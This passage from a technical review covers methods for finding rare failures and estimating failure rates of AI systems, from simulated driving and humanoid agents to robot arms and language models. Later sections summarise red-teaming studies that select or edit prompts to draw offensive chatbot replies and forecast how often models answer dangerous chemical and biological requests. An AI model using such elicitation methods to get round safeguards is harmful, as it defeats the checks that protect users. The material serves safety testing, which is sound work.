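This approach relies on the finished agent failing in ways related to how its predecessors failed, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. If the finished agent fails for a reason that never affected the weaker agents, the log contains no examples of that kind of failure.

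The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, considers the assumption plausible and in line with its reviewer's experience of training neural networks. But the reviewer describes a case where the assumption would fail. An agent might learn how to start a car late in training. Settings with a car would be harmless before then, because the agent couldn't use the car, but would afterward be among the most dangerous.

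A predictor trained mostly on earlier episodes would have seen many settings with a car and almost no accidents, so it would give these settings low scores. The filter would then be worse than random testing at finding this failure, because it would discard the settings where the failure occurs. The training stage helps only if the log includes a good number of episodes from after the agent learned to start the car.

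This problem probably matters less for the simulated car and the humanoid, which do the same thing throughout training and gradually get better at it. It is more serious for agents that gain new abilities as they train. A more capable agent may also attempt harder manoeuvres. For example, an agent that drives faster can crash on bends that earlier, slower versions took safely.

### Reusing a search from one version to the next

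Companies also test each version they release, and each round of tests can provide data for the next. Corso and Kochenderfer studied this in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (2020) for a form of directed search similar to adaptive stress testing. They treat the cost of testing earlier versions as already spent, since the developers had to test them anyway.

They distinguish a system that improves from version to version from a group of systems that are equally competent but behave differently. In one example of improvement, a simulated car's blind spot shrinks from 30 degrees to 6 degrees over ten versions, and the search algorithm controls a pedestrian crossing the car's path. In the matching group, each car has its blind spot in a different place. They built a similar pair of tests in a small grid world, where the algorithm controls an opponent that tries to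 collide with the system.

The simplest way to reuse a search is to take the network that learned to cause failures in the previous version and retrain its last layer. Searches that did this started out better than searches that began from scratch, but usually ended up worse. A better method kept the networks from all the earlier searches, added a new one, and learned how much weight to give each network in each situation, so it could give little weight to old networks that were no longer useful.

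For the improving car, this sometimes matched a search from scratch with less than a tenth of the training. In the grid world, it needed half as much training in the best cases for the improving system, but took longer than starting from scratch for the comparable systems. Corso and Kochenderfer fixed this by also learning to translate between the old system's situations and the new one's, which reduced the training by up to half.

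These results concern a different kind of search, but the pattern probably applies to filters too. Old data helps most when the new system is an improved version of the old one, and much less when the developers redesigned it or someone else built it. For example, SDC-Scissor's classifiers transferred poorly between two different driving programs.

The benefit of training on earlier evaluations also shrank as the system improved. Corso and Kochenderfer attribute this to later versions being harder to break. A team with many versions can therefore expect its older data to become less useful.

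### Checking the assumption on later versions

A tester can check how well a predictor transfers before relying on it, often without running new tests, by training it on early versions and seeing how well it would have found the failures already logged for later versions.

Suppose a developer divides a training log into ten stages of 20,000 episodes each and trains a predictor on the first five. In stage seven, the agent fails in 200 episodes, or 1%. If the 2% of settings with the highest scores include 120 of those failures, the recall is 60% and the lift is 30. The developer repeats the calculation for stages eight and nine. A lift that stays near 30 suggests that the agent keeps failing in the same kinds of settings, while a drop to 10 and then to 3 suggests that the failures are changing and that the predictor will be of little use for the finished agent.

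The calculation works only if the settings at each stage came from the same distribution, because making the settings harder during training also changes the failures. Uesato and colleagues found that robustness could fall as well as rise during training, so the tester should compare the versions' failure rates rather than assume that the latest version is the most robust.

Splitting the log by time matters because a random held-out sample contains failures of the same weak versions that the predictor learned from, so a good result on it is weak evidence of how the predictor will do on the finished agent. Biagiola and Tonella's humanoid classifier had a precision of 62% and a recall of 48% on held-out episodes, by far the best of their three. Yet it helped the least of the three when they used it to filter tests of the finished agent, where the average number of failures rounds to 1 per 100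 tests with or without the filter. Their held-out sample left out only the first 5% of the log, so it probably contained many failures from early in training.

Checks of this kind cannot fully cover a very reliable system. An agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes will probably not fail in a stage of 20,000, so the tester has to extrapolate from versions that fail far more often. The checks would miss a new kind of failure that appears only in the last versions.

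The search results also give some evidence of whether the predictor works. If the filtered tests find a failure within a few dozen runs, the filter was useful, whatever the earlier checks showed. If 1,000 filtered tests find nothing, the system may be safer than the tester thought, or the predictor may be choosing settings where only earlier versions failed. The filtered tests alone can't distinguish these explanations, so the tester also needs to run some tests that the filter did not choose.

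## Missed failures and estimates of the failure rate

If ten of 200 filtered tests end in a crash, the tester knows that the car can crash, but not how often it does. The share of filtered tests that fail, here 5%, is far above the failure rate p, as in the example with 100,000 tracks. The tests may also never reveal a kind of crash to which the predictor assigns a probability near zero.

Suppose the tracks fall into two regions. Region A contains 1% of the tracks, and the car crashes on 10% of its runs there. Region B contains the other 99%, and the car crashes on 0.1% of its runs there. The failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00199, and each region contributes about half of it. The predictor correctly scores tracks in A at 0.1 but scores tracks in B at 0.00001, which is 100 times too low.

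### What a threshold hides

With a threshold of 0.05, every test is in region A. About 10% of the tests fail, which is 50 times the true rate. The tester can correct for the selection by multiplying 10% by the acceptance rate of 1%, which gives 0.001. This is region A's correct contribution to the overall failure rate, but it leaves out the failures in region B.

Running more tests doesn't correct the estimate, which is still 0.001 after a million tests. The tester can't tell from the log that half of the crashes are missing. Best-of-n selection has nearly the same problem. A batch of 1,000 almost always contains a track from region A, so the tester hardly ever runs the car in region B.

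### Random acceptance and importance weights

Rejection sampling, which accepts each candidate with probability f(x)^α, can avoid this because every track with a score above zero has some chance of being tested. The tester then corrects for the unequal chances by giving each failure an *importance weight*. If the filter accepts a certain kind of track 20% of the time, each crash on such a track counts as five, to account for the crashes that similar, discarded tracks would have produced.

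These corrections cancel out on average. Let f*(x) be the true failure probability of setting x. The tester accepts the setting with probability f(x)^α, then sees a failure with probability f*(x) and counts it as 1/f(x)^α failures. The expected count is f(x)^α × f*(x) × 1/f(x)^α = f*(x), whatever the score was. Dividing the total weighted failures by the number of candidates therefore gives an *unbiased* estimate of p, one that is right on average over many repetitions.

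In the version used by Uesato and colleagues, the tester fixes the number of tests, T, in advance. The estimate is

(Z/T) × the sum of 1/f(x)^α over all observed failures,

where Z is the average acceptance probability. The tester calculates Z by scoring a large number of extra candidates, which doesn't require running the system.

A bad predictor doesn't bias the estimate, as long as it never gives a score of zero to a setting that can fail. But it can make the estimate vary so much that a single result is useless.

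### Why the square root is best

The best value of α is the one that makes the estimate vary least. Suppose the predictor is perfect, so f = f*. Each test adds Z/f^α to the sum if it fails and nothing if it doesn't. Averaging the square of this amount over the accepted settings gives

E[f^α] × E[f^(1−α)],

where E is the average over settings drawn at random. The variance of the estimate is this product minus p², divided by T.

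The product is the same for α and 1 − α. It equals p at α = 0, which is random testing, and also at α = 1 if every setting has some chance of failing. Accepting settings in proportion to their failure probability (α = 1) is therefore no better than random testing. Random testing uses too many runs on safe tracks, while α = 1 uses too many on a few dangerous tracks and too few on the many tracks with a small risk.

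At α = 1/2 the product is (E[√f])². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the square of an average product is at most the product of the average squares, shows that no other α gives a smaller value:

(E[√f])² = (E[f^(α/2) × f^((1−α)/2)])² ≤ E[f^α] × E[f^(1−α)].

Uesato and colleagues use the same inequality to prove the stronger result that no other way of choosing settings at random has a lower variance.

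The square root matters only because outcomes are partly random. If repeated tests on a track always gave the same result, a perfect predictor would score every track 0 or 1, and every α would select the same tracks. Every test would then end in a crash and carry the same weight, so the estimate wouldn't vary.

### A stable estimate that is half the true rate

The next table applies α = 1/2 to the two regions, with 200 evaluations.

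| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of settings | 1% | 99% |
| True failure probability | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Predictor's score | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| Chance of a test | 32% | 0.32% |
| Expected tests | 100 | 100 |
| Expected failures | 10 | 0.1 |
| Amount each failure adds to the estimate | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The tester will probably see about ten failures, all from region A, and estimate p at 0.001. The usual 95% confidence interval is about 0.0004 to 0.0016, which doesn't include the true value of 0.00199. The chance of seeing no failures from region B is (1 − 0.0005)^200, or about 90%.

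In the other 10% of cases, a single crash in region B adds 0.01 and raises the estimate to about 0.011, more than five times the true rate. The average over all cases equals the true rate, but nearly every individual estimate is either half that rate or several times it.

The standard error calculated from a typical log is about 31% of the estimate, but the real one is about 158% of p. 200 random tests would give the same real standard error, so the filter doesn't make the estimate more precise in this example. Random testing would, however, have a 67% chance of finding no failures, which would show the tester that 200 tests were too few. With the filter, the ten failures make the estimate look more reliable than it is.

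*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns of it in estimates for language models. If the sampling method rarely reaches some failures, their weights become very large, and the estimate can vary widely or collapse even though the tester sees more failures than before.

A tester can get some warning by grouping the tests by score. Here, about 100 tests had very low scores and none failed. By the 3/N rule, this shows only that the failure probability in that group is probably below 3%. Since the group represents 99% of all tracks, p could be as high as about 0.03, or 30 times the estimate. The tester would need about 6,000 filtered tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a crash in region B.

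### Results for driving and the humanoid

The next table compares Uesato and colleagues' median search results with the number of runs they needed to estimate p to within a factor of three 95% of the time.

| | Random testing | With the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, finding a crash | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Driving, estimating p | 11,000 | 750 | 15-fold |
| Humanoid, finding a fall | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |
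| Humanoid, estimating p | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

For the humanoid, the saving makes it practical to estimate the failure rate. At about 2.5 seconds per episode, the 510,000 episodes needed for random testing take 15 days to simulate, while the 15,000 needed for the filtered estimate take about 10 hours. Random testing would need more episodes than the developers used for training, and the filtered estimate needs about a twentieth as many as training.

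The researchers argue that these savings also show good coverage, since the estimates would vary enormously if the predictor badly undersampled any kind of failure. But the two-region example shows that a single evaluation usually doesn't reveal this variation, so a tester can't rely on one to confirm coverage. The researchers had better evidence than a tester normally has, because they repeated the estimates many times and compared them with reference values from 5 million random driving runs and 20 million random humanoid runs.

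The factor of three is still a loose tolerance, because an estimate that missed half of the failure probability would pass, as would the estimate of 0.001 in the two-region example. The predictor also kept a clear advantage over random testing with narrower and wider ranges, so a large gap in coverage seems unlikely in these two domains.

### Why estimation gains less than search

Even a perfect predictor would save fewer tests when estimating the failure rate than when searching for a failure. In the two-region example, a tester who only wants a crash can run every test in region A, where the car crashes 50 times as often as on a random track. Estimating p also requires tests in region B. With correct scores and α = 1/2, about 91% of the tests are in region B, and random testing needs only about 1.7 times as many tests for the estimate.

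As in the medical surveys, the difference depends on how many of the cases lie outside the high-risk group. If region B were completely safe, a perfect predictor would reduce the number of tests 100-fold for both tasks.

Errors in the predictor add to the difference. By the earlier calculation, the humanoid filter discarded about two thirds of the falls during the search. This did no harm because the tester needed to find only one. Estimating the failure rate requires accounting for the discarded falls too, which takes a less selective rule and more tests.

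### Choosing the most reliable agent

Imprecise estimates can still be useful for comparing agents. In the comparison of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, random testing found no falls for 36. The weighted estimates quickly showed which versions were weaker, and the version chosen using these estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen with random testing.

To check this, Uesato and colleagues ran each version 160,000 times at random, a total of 8 million episodes and 231 days of processor time. Two versions never fell. The researchers counted each as having a failure rate of 1 in 160,000, so the real improvement may be larger.

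The last version was not the most reliable. The paper attributes this to the agent seeing too few failures late in training to learn much from them.

If the predictor misses the same share of failures in every version, the estimated failure rates are all too low by the same factor, but the ranking of the versions is still right. The ranking can be wrong if one version has an unusual kind of failure that the predictor misses.

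### Making very low scores less likely

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method will often underestimate the failure rate, p, if the predictor's scores are too low for some settings. They give two reasons why this may not happen often.

A predictor trained on weaker versions of the agent tends to give scores that are too high. This improves coverage only if the scores of settings that look safe are raised by a larger factor than the rest, because raising every score by the same factor doesn't change which settings the tester favours.

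The other reason is the design of the humanoid predictor, which compares each new pose with the 32 most similar poses in its training data. If none of them is very similar, the score moves towards 1/2, and with α = 1/2 the tester accepts such a pose about 71% of the time. This helps the tester catch failures in unfamiliar poses, but not in a pose that closely resembles many safe ones and is dangerous for the finished agent.

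### A proof that the error can stay hidden

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that importance sampling can underestimate the failure rate while appearing precise when it misses one of two failure regions, so the problem isn't limited to invented examples with badly chosen scores.

Their theorem describes the setting with a single number X, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system fails if X is at least γ or at most −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3. The tester knows only about the failures above γ, so they draw samples from a normal distribution centred on γ and weight the results. The true relative error of this estimate grows exponentially with γ. But unless the number of samples also grows exponentially, the estimate is almost always close to the probability of the known failures alone, and the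 error calculated from the samples is small.

For example, let X be the sharpness of a bend, positive for left and negative for right. Suppose the car crashes if X is at least 4 or at most −3.6, so γ = 4 and k = 0.9. The true failure rate is about 0.00019, and five sixths of that comes from right-hand bends. A tester who draws 10,000 samples centred on 4 will get an estimate of about 0.00003, a sixth of the true rate, with a calculated standard error of only 2%. Each sample has about a 1 in 70 trillion chance of being a right-hand bend sharp enough to cause a crash, so the tester will almost certainly not see the mistake.

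The theorem is about a shifted normal distribution, but the same effect occurs when a learned predictor gives one kind of failure almost no chance of being tested. Methods that adapt as they run can also miss a failure region. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* describes a 2025 example with three failure regions, where adaptive methods easily overlook the third as failures become rarer, which biases the estimated failure rate.

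### A classifier that misses no failures

Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound on p with a classifier that never labels a failing setting as safe. A limited number of tests normally isn't enough to guarantee this, so Arief and colleagues make it possible by assuming *orthogonal monotonicity*, which means that if the system fails in one setting, it also fails in every setting that is at least as extreme in every respect.

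Suppose tests vary only in the car's speed and the sharpness of the bend. If the car passes at 60 km/h on a bend of sharpness 3, the condition implies that it would also pass at 50 km/h on a bend of sharpness 2. One passed test therefore clears every setting that is no faster and no sharper. We can't infer from it whether the car would pass at 70 km/h on a bend of sharpness 1, because the speed is higher but the bend is gentler.

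The method has three steps:

1. The tester collects results with any search method that finds enough failures.
2. A neural network learns to separate failures from passes. The tester then adjusts its threshold until every setting it labels safe is one that a passed test has cleared.
3. The tester finds the most likely settings in different parts of the remaining region, draws samples around all of them, and uses importance weights to estimate the probability that a random setting falls in that region.

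The settings not labeled safe include every failure, so their total probability is an upper bound on the failure rate p. If the classifier is poor, it labels too few settings safe, and the bound is higher than necessary but still valid. Estimating this probability requires only the classifier's output, not runs of the system. A similar procedure that starts from failed tests gives a lower bound.

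A simpler version doesn't use the network and treats every setting as a possible failure unless a passed test has ruled it out. This is also valid, but the resulting region has such a jagged boundary that the method has to sample around far too many points.

### How well the bounds worked

The first experiment was a mathematical example with two failure regions and failure probabilities as low as 4 × 10⁻²⁴. A simple version of the cross-entropy method found only one region and underestimated the probability by about 50%, though its estimated error was usually below 5%. Adaptive multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones, was 30% to 40% too low. The bounds from the neural network always contained the true value, even though the network was trained on samples from the flawed cross-entropy method. The upper bound from the simpler version was up to 100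 times looser.

An extended paper by Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, adds two more mathematical tests. In one, a setting is a point in five dimensions and fails if it lies far enough from the centre in any direction. The cross-entropy method underestimated the failure probability even when it sampled around 75 different points, while the new method gave valid upper bounds. In the other, the task was to estimate the probability that a ten-step random walk exceeds a limit, and the upper bounds were at most 2.5 times the true value.

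In the experiment closest to the running example, a simulated car controlled by a standard formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, followed a human driver for 60 seconds. The driver in front changed acceleration at random every four seconds, so 15 numbers described each setting. A collision counted as a failure. For the version with the weakest brakes, Arief and colleagues say that about 1,000 simulation runs, which take 400 seconds, are enough to check whether the crash rate is below 1 in 100 million, compared with 3.7 months of random testing.

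This result is harder to verify than the others. Random testing found no crashes, so there was no true value to compare with the bounds. The simpler cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting gave lower estimates than two more flexible methods, which suggests that they missed some crashes. But the upper bound is valid only if the crashes satisfy the monotonicity condition.

### How realistic the condition is

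To support the condition, the researchers varied the first five of the 15 numbers two at a time, held the others constant, and checked the pattern of crashes. This covers 10 of the 105 possible pairs. They found no exceptions, but they claim only that the driving task comes close to satisfying the condition.

An exception might occur when the car in front brakes twice. If it brakes gently and then very hard, the car behind may be travelling too fast to stop. If the first braking is also hard, the car behind may already have slowed down when the second starts, so this case might be safer even though it is more extreme in every respect.

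The condition looks less plausible for the other systems. Bending every joint further doesn't necessarily make a humanoid pose more dangerous, because one joint can balance another. In the 2026 lane-keeping tests, the danger came from the order of the road sections, with a long straight leading into a sharp bend. A tester may be able to choose better features, such as speed at the start of the bend, but would need to know in advance which features make failure more likely.

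The argument also fails when outcomes are random. Arief and colleagues assume that a given setting either always fails or never does. This holds in their driving test because the 15 numbers include all the randomness. But if a humanoid falls from a certain pose on one run in ten, it will usually pass a single test there, and that pass would wrongly imply that every less extreme pose is safe.

Even where the condition holds, the bound becomes loose when many numbers describe a setting. If two independent numbers describe each setting, one random setting has a 1 in 4 chance of being less extreme than another in both. With 15 independent numbers, the chance of being less extreme in all of them is 1 in 32,768, so each passed test rules out failure in very few other settings.

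The tester can look for violations in the log, such as a setting that passed although a less extreme one failed. One clear violation disproves the condition if outcomes aren't random, but finding none doesn't prove it. With 15 numbers, finding none is even weaker evidence, because few pairs of tests are comparable.

The driving model is also much simpler than a commercial system. According to *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers had previously demonstrated learned importance sampling only on academic planners such as the Intelligent Driver Model. Its tests on a commercial self-driving truck system found failures that random testing missed, but this evidence about search does not establish whether an upper bound would hold. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) tries another approach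 to estimation. It combines a guarantee for a limited number of samples with an explicit description of the failures, so that a tester can evaluate how many of them the samples cover.

### Running random tests in parallel

Random testing doesn't depend on the predictor or on any assumption about the shape of the failure region, so Uesato and colleagues suggest running it alongside the filtered tests. If the random tests find several failures, the tester uses the failure rate estimated from them, and otherwise the estimate from the filtered tests. As with the split budget for failure search, this takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone.

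In the two-region example, 3,000 random tests would find about six failures, three from each region, and give an estimate near 0.002. If the 3,000 filtered tests had given an estimate of 0.001, the tester would have reason to look for failures the predictor missed.

The tester can also pool all the tests instead of choosing between two estimates. Each failure is then weighted by the setting's probability under random testing divided by its probability in the pooled tests. If half of the tests are random, every setting has at least half its original probability, so no weight can exceed two. This limits the error that a very low score can cause, and keeps the estimate's variance to at most about twice what the same number of random tests would give.

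The safeguard is weakest when failures are so rare that the random tests find none. Under the rule, the tester then uses the filtered estimate, even though an underestimate is hardest to notice in this case. The tester can make this clear by reporting both results. For the humanoid, 15,000 random episodes without a fall would show only that the failure rate p is probably below 1 in 5,000, while the filtered estimate might be 1 in 110,000. Only the predictor supports the 22-fold difference, and checking it independently would take hundreds of thousands of random episodes.

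## Filtering tests for language models, AI agents and robots

Generating and scoring a track for the simulated car takes far less time than driving on it. Tests of language models, AI agents and physical robots don't always have this gap. A filter saves money only if the evaluations it avoids cost more than the extra candidates it needs, so the first thing to compare is what each kind of test costs.

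### What each kind of test costs

The simplest test of a language model consists of one prompt, one response and a verdict from an automatic grader, which is often another language model. Grading costs little. *Beyond Task Completion* (2025), a study of AI agents (language models that use tools and act over many steps), reports a total of about $0.06 and 15 seconds for a language model to grade all its test scenarios. Generating a prompt with a language model can cost about as much as testing it, but prompts from a public dataset or a log of user requests cost almost nothing.

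Whether a predictor is worth building also depends on the absolute cost of finding failures without one. If a test costs a tenth of a cent and the model fails on 1 prompt in 1,000, random testing finds a failure for a dollar on average, so a predictor isn't worth a week of work. If the model fails on one prompt in a billion, finding a failure this way costs a million dollars on average.

When people grade the conversations, their time accounts for most of the cost. In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) ran 470 tests of 50 turns each, or 23,500 turns. Reading them at ten seconds per turn would take one person about 65 hours. Bousetouane, whose company makes the testing tool used in the study, argues that experts should write reusable tests and scoring rules in advance instead of reviewing every run.

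A tester can also run every test and filter afterwards, so that people check only the responses most likely to be wrong. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares methods for doing this with language models that classify code. Methods designed to find failures often found more of them than random sampling did, and the model's own confidence was among the most useful signals. Filtering this way reduces the amount of checking but not the number of runs, because the tester has to run the model to get its confidence.

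Agent tests need more preparation. *ProbeAgent* (2026) points out that a test needs a working environment, a task the agent can solve and a program that checks the outcome. As with physical test tracks, a filter saves much more if it can score a written description of the test before anyone builds it. Grading can also be expensive. In *Beyond Task Completion*, a grader that was itself an agent cost about $0.95 and took 15 minutes in total, which was 16 times the cost and 62 times the duration of the language-model grader.

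The next table applies the hypothetical filter from the cost calculations, with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, to illustrative prices. One unit is the cost of one language model response.

| Test | Generate | Score | Evaluate | Saving per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly written prompt, automatic grader | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.5-fold |
| Existing prompt, automatic grader | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 13-fold |
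| Conversation graded by a person | 1 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 15-fold |
| Agent run, environment built before scoring | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.5-fold |
| Agent run, description scored first | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 15-fold |
| Robot trial, edited photograph scored first | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 15-fold |

Filtering is therefore a poor fit for an agent run, even one that takes hours, if preparing the test takes just as long. It suits a physical robot only if the tester can score a setting before arranging the room.

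### Predicting robot failures from edited photographs

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied a robot arm that picks objects up from a table, using one camera overhead and another on its wrist. Its *policy*, the network that turns camera images into movements, learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations under the same lighting and on the same pink mat. The researchers found a way to predict which changes to the scene would make the policy fail, without trying those changes on the robot.

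Their method, RoboART, has four steps:

1. An image-editing model alters photographs from the start of ordinary episodes, for example by adding a person or turning the mat blue. It makes four versions of each photograph, and a second model picks the best one or rejects them all.
2. The policy's own network processes each edited photograph. RoboART takes the network's internal description of the scene, which is a list of numbers, and measures how far it is from the most similar descriptions of ordinary scenes.
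3. RoboART flags a photograph as anomalous if this distance exceeds a threshold. The policy succeeds in about 65% of ordinary trials, so the threshold is set to flag about 35% of ordinary photographs.
4. The predicted success rate for each change is the share of its edited photographs that RoboART doesn't flag.

This predictor doesn't need labels showing which photographs came before a failure. It learns what ordinary scenes look like to the policy, and is based on the assumption that the policy will fail more often in unfamiliar ones. The only test result it uses is the ordinary success rate, which the researchers measured with 30 trials per policy.

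They then checked the predictions on the real robot with two policies, one that outputs a continuous series of movements and a hybrid that can also choose a point for a conventional motion planner to reach. They tested each policy under twelve changes: three colours of lighting, three background colours, four distracting objects, a person near the table and a different table height. They ran at least 20 trials per policy for each change, more than 500 in total.

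| | Hybrid policy | Movement-only policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted success rate | 10 points | 19 points |
| Rank correlation between predicted and real success rates | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error using real photographs | 20 points | 21 points |
| Rank correlation using real photographs | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that RoboART put all twelve changes in the right order. Its most useful prediction was that changing the table height by a few centimetres would lower the success rate far more than having a person stand nearby. The height change did cut the success rate from about 65% to 10%, while the person made little difference.

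Some of the error comes from the small number of trials. With 20 trials and 100 edited photographs per change, chance alone would produce an average error of up to about 10 points. This could explain all of the error for the hybrid policy but only about half for the other policy. Majumdar and colleagues attribute more of the error to chance, describing 19 points as roughly within the noise.

The last two rows of the table come from running the same detector on photographs of the real altered scenes. The errors were no smaller, so unrealistic editing was probably not the main problem. However, this comparison is noisy because it used only about 20 photographs per change.

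The researchers also used the predictions to improve the hybrid policy. They recorded about 100 new demonstrations under each of the three changes that RoboART rated worst, then continued training. Success rates rose two- to sevenfold under those changes and two- to fivefold under other lighting and background colours. They didn't test training on the same amount of new data from randomly chosen changes, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using the predictions to choose the data.

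RoboART can't detect a danger that a photograph doesn't show, such as a heavier object that looks the same. It considers only the first moment of an episode and tests only the changes that a person thought to list. Edited images have flaws, including shadows that don't match the new lighting and objects whose appearance is inconsistent between camera views.

The failures here were also common. The policy failed in about 35% of ordinary trials and 90% of trials with the changed table height, a ratio of 2.6. Finding a failure that occurs once in 1,000 ordinary trials would be much harder. The threshold would have to flag only the strangest 0.1% of ordinary photographs, and the tester would need thousands of photographs to know where to set it. But a filter would also be more useful in that case, because 1,000 random trials would take ten hours at the researchers' pace of about 100 demonstrations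 per hour.

### Choosing prompts for a chatbot

For language models, the clearest comparison between a filter and random testing is in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023). Lee, Lee and colleagues searched five collections of prompts for ones that made a chatbot, BlenderBot-3B, give offensive responses. They could test 20,000 prompts from each collection.

The simplest filter used a classifier to score how offensive each prompt was and ran the prompts with the highest scores. A more elaborate version also learned from the results during testing, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result for a new prompt from the results for similar ones and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. This version also favoured prompts unlike those that had already caused failures. The table shows the share of tested prompts that led to an offensive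 response.

| Collection | Prompts available | Random testing | Simple filter | Filter that learns from results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model Bloom | 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Written by the model OPT-66B | 500,000 | 4.2% | 41.5% | 52.5% |
| ConvAI2 | 116,000 | 1.1% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 63,000 | 2.8% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 63,000 | 25.2% | 57.2% | 57.5% |

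The simple filter had a lift of about 10 on the two large collections and 2 to 4 on the three smaller ones, where the lift could not have been much higher. For example, testing 20,000 of 63,000 prompts means accepting 32% of them, which limits the lift to about 3. These figures imply that the filter found roughly three quarters of all the failures in each of the smaller collections.

The predictor achieved this without being accurate. For the Bloom prompts, the lift was nearly 10 even though the correlation between the prompt's offensiveness and the response's score was only 0.24.

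Part of the gain may not be real, because the classifier that scored the prompts also scored the responses, and it scored each response together with its prompt. An offensive prompt could therefore raise the offensiveness score of a harmless reply. Lee and colleagues reduced this concern by removing all the prompts that the classifier labeled offensive and repeating the test on two collections. The simple filter still had a lift of about 5 on the Bloom prompts and 4 on ConvAI2.

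The same rule did worse than random selection on GPT-3, a language model that continued a given text. Choosing the most toxic opening texts produced toxic continuations 24% of the time, compared with 34% for random selection. The filter that learned from test results reached 59%. As with long roads, the obvious rule favored the wrong tests, and correcting it took test results.

Lee and colleagues also tried a directed search that replaced words in the prompts. It raised the share of offensive responses from BlenderBot to between 40% and 72%, but the edited prompts no longer came from the original collections.

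In *ProEval*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply similar statistics to estimating a model's performance. They start with a pre-trained Gaussian process, which can make useful predictions from few new results. They report needing 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods to estimate performance to within 1%, while also finding more varied failures. That precision is enough for comparing models on a benchmark, but not for measuring rare failures. If a model fails on 1 prompt in 1,000, an estimate of zero is off by only 0.1 percentage points, which is within that margin.

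### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt, so each prompt has its own failure probability, as each track did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the *elicitation probability* and uses the highest values in a small random sample of prompts to forecast the highest value among many more prompts.

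Suppose that 1 prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. The method assumes that it halves again each time prompts become ten times rarer, so 1 prompt in 10,000 should reach 10⁻², and 1 in 100,000 should reach 10⁻¹. The method converts each probability p to −log(−log p), which turns this pattern into a straight line, and fits the line to the ten highest values in the sample.

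They tested the forecasts on several Claude models with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to the whole sample instead of its highest values, underestimated the true value 72% of the time.

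Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific piece of text, which a developer can calculate in a single pass through the model. Measuring the probability of any useful answer takes far more computation. Jones and colleagues did this by sampling at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, at least a million in total. They suggest stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to be among the worst, which would be a kind of filter, but leave this to later work.

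*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tests a closely related idea. Its method starts with a few responses to each prompt, ranks the prompts that haven't yet caused a failure, and uses the remaining budget on the highest-ranked ones. This found more hidden failures on AIR-Bench, a set of safety tests. Results were in the same direction on StrongREJECT, where failures were sparse.

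Choosing prompts helps less when the risk is spread over many of them. Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one harmful response could be high even when no single prompt was likely to produce one. Forecasts can still help a tester decide where to get candidate prompts. In one experiment, the tester could spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from a better one. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time.

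*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied much rarer events in much smaller models, with one to four layers. Wu and Hilton fed the models random text and estimated how often each would choose a particular next *token*, a word or part of a word. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Measuring them took about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and type of text, whereas the estimation methods could run the model only about 65,000 times.

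One approach searched for inputs that would produce the token, then used importance weights to correct for the search. The other, which didn't need to find such an input, recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, split each record into two parts, and combined parts from different inputs. This turned 65,000 records into about 4 billion artificial ones. Both approaches did better than random testing, and the search approach did best.

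Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both methods. The search often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, while recombined records tended to give estimates that were too high because the two parts aren't independent. They also point out that the earlier comparison adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't know. Their own method, which applies adaptive multilevel splitting to the model's internal activity, was more accurate than recombination in two of the three models and about equal in the third. But recombination can be the better choice if an underestimate is much worse than an overestimate.

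These methods need access to the model's internals, and the experiments cover only small models and single tokens. It isn't clear that they would work for a failure such as an agent deleting the wrong files, which can happen through many different sequences of words.

### Selecting tasks for agents

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of a failure filter on agent runs that last for hours. The closest study is *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), which covers 13 coding agents on tasks from the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, where an agent must fix a problem in real software. In the most successful methods, a language model judged each task's difficulty, and the tester ran the hardest tasks first.

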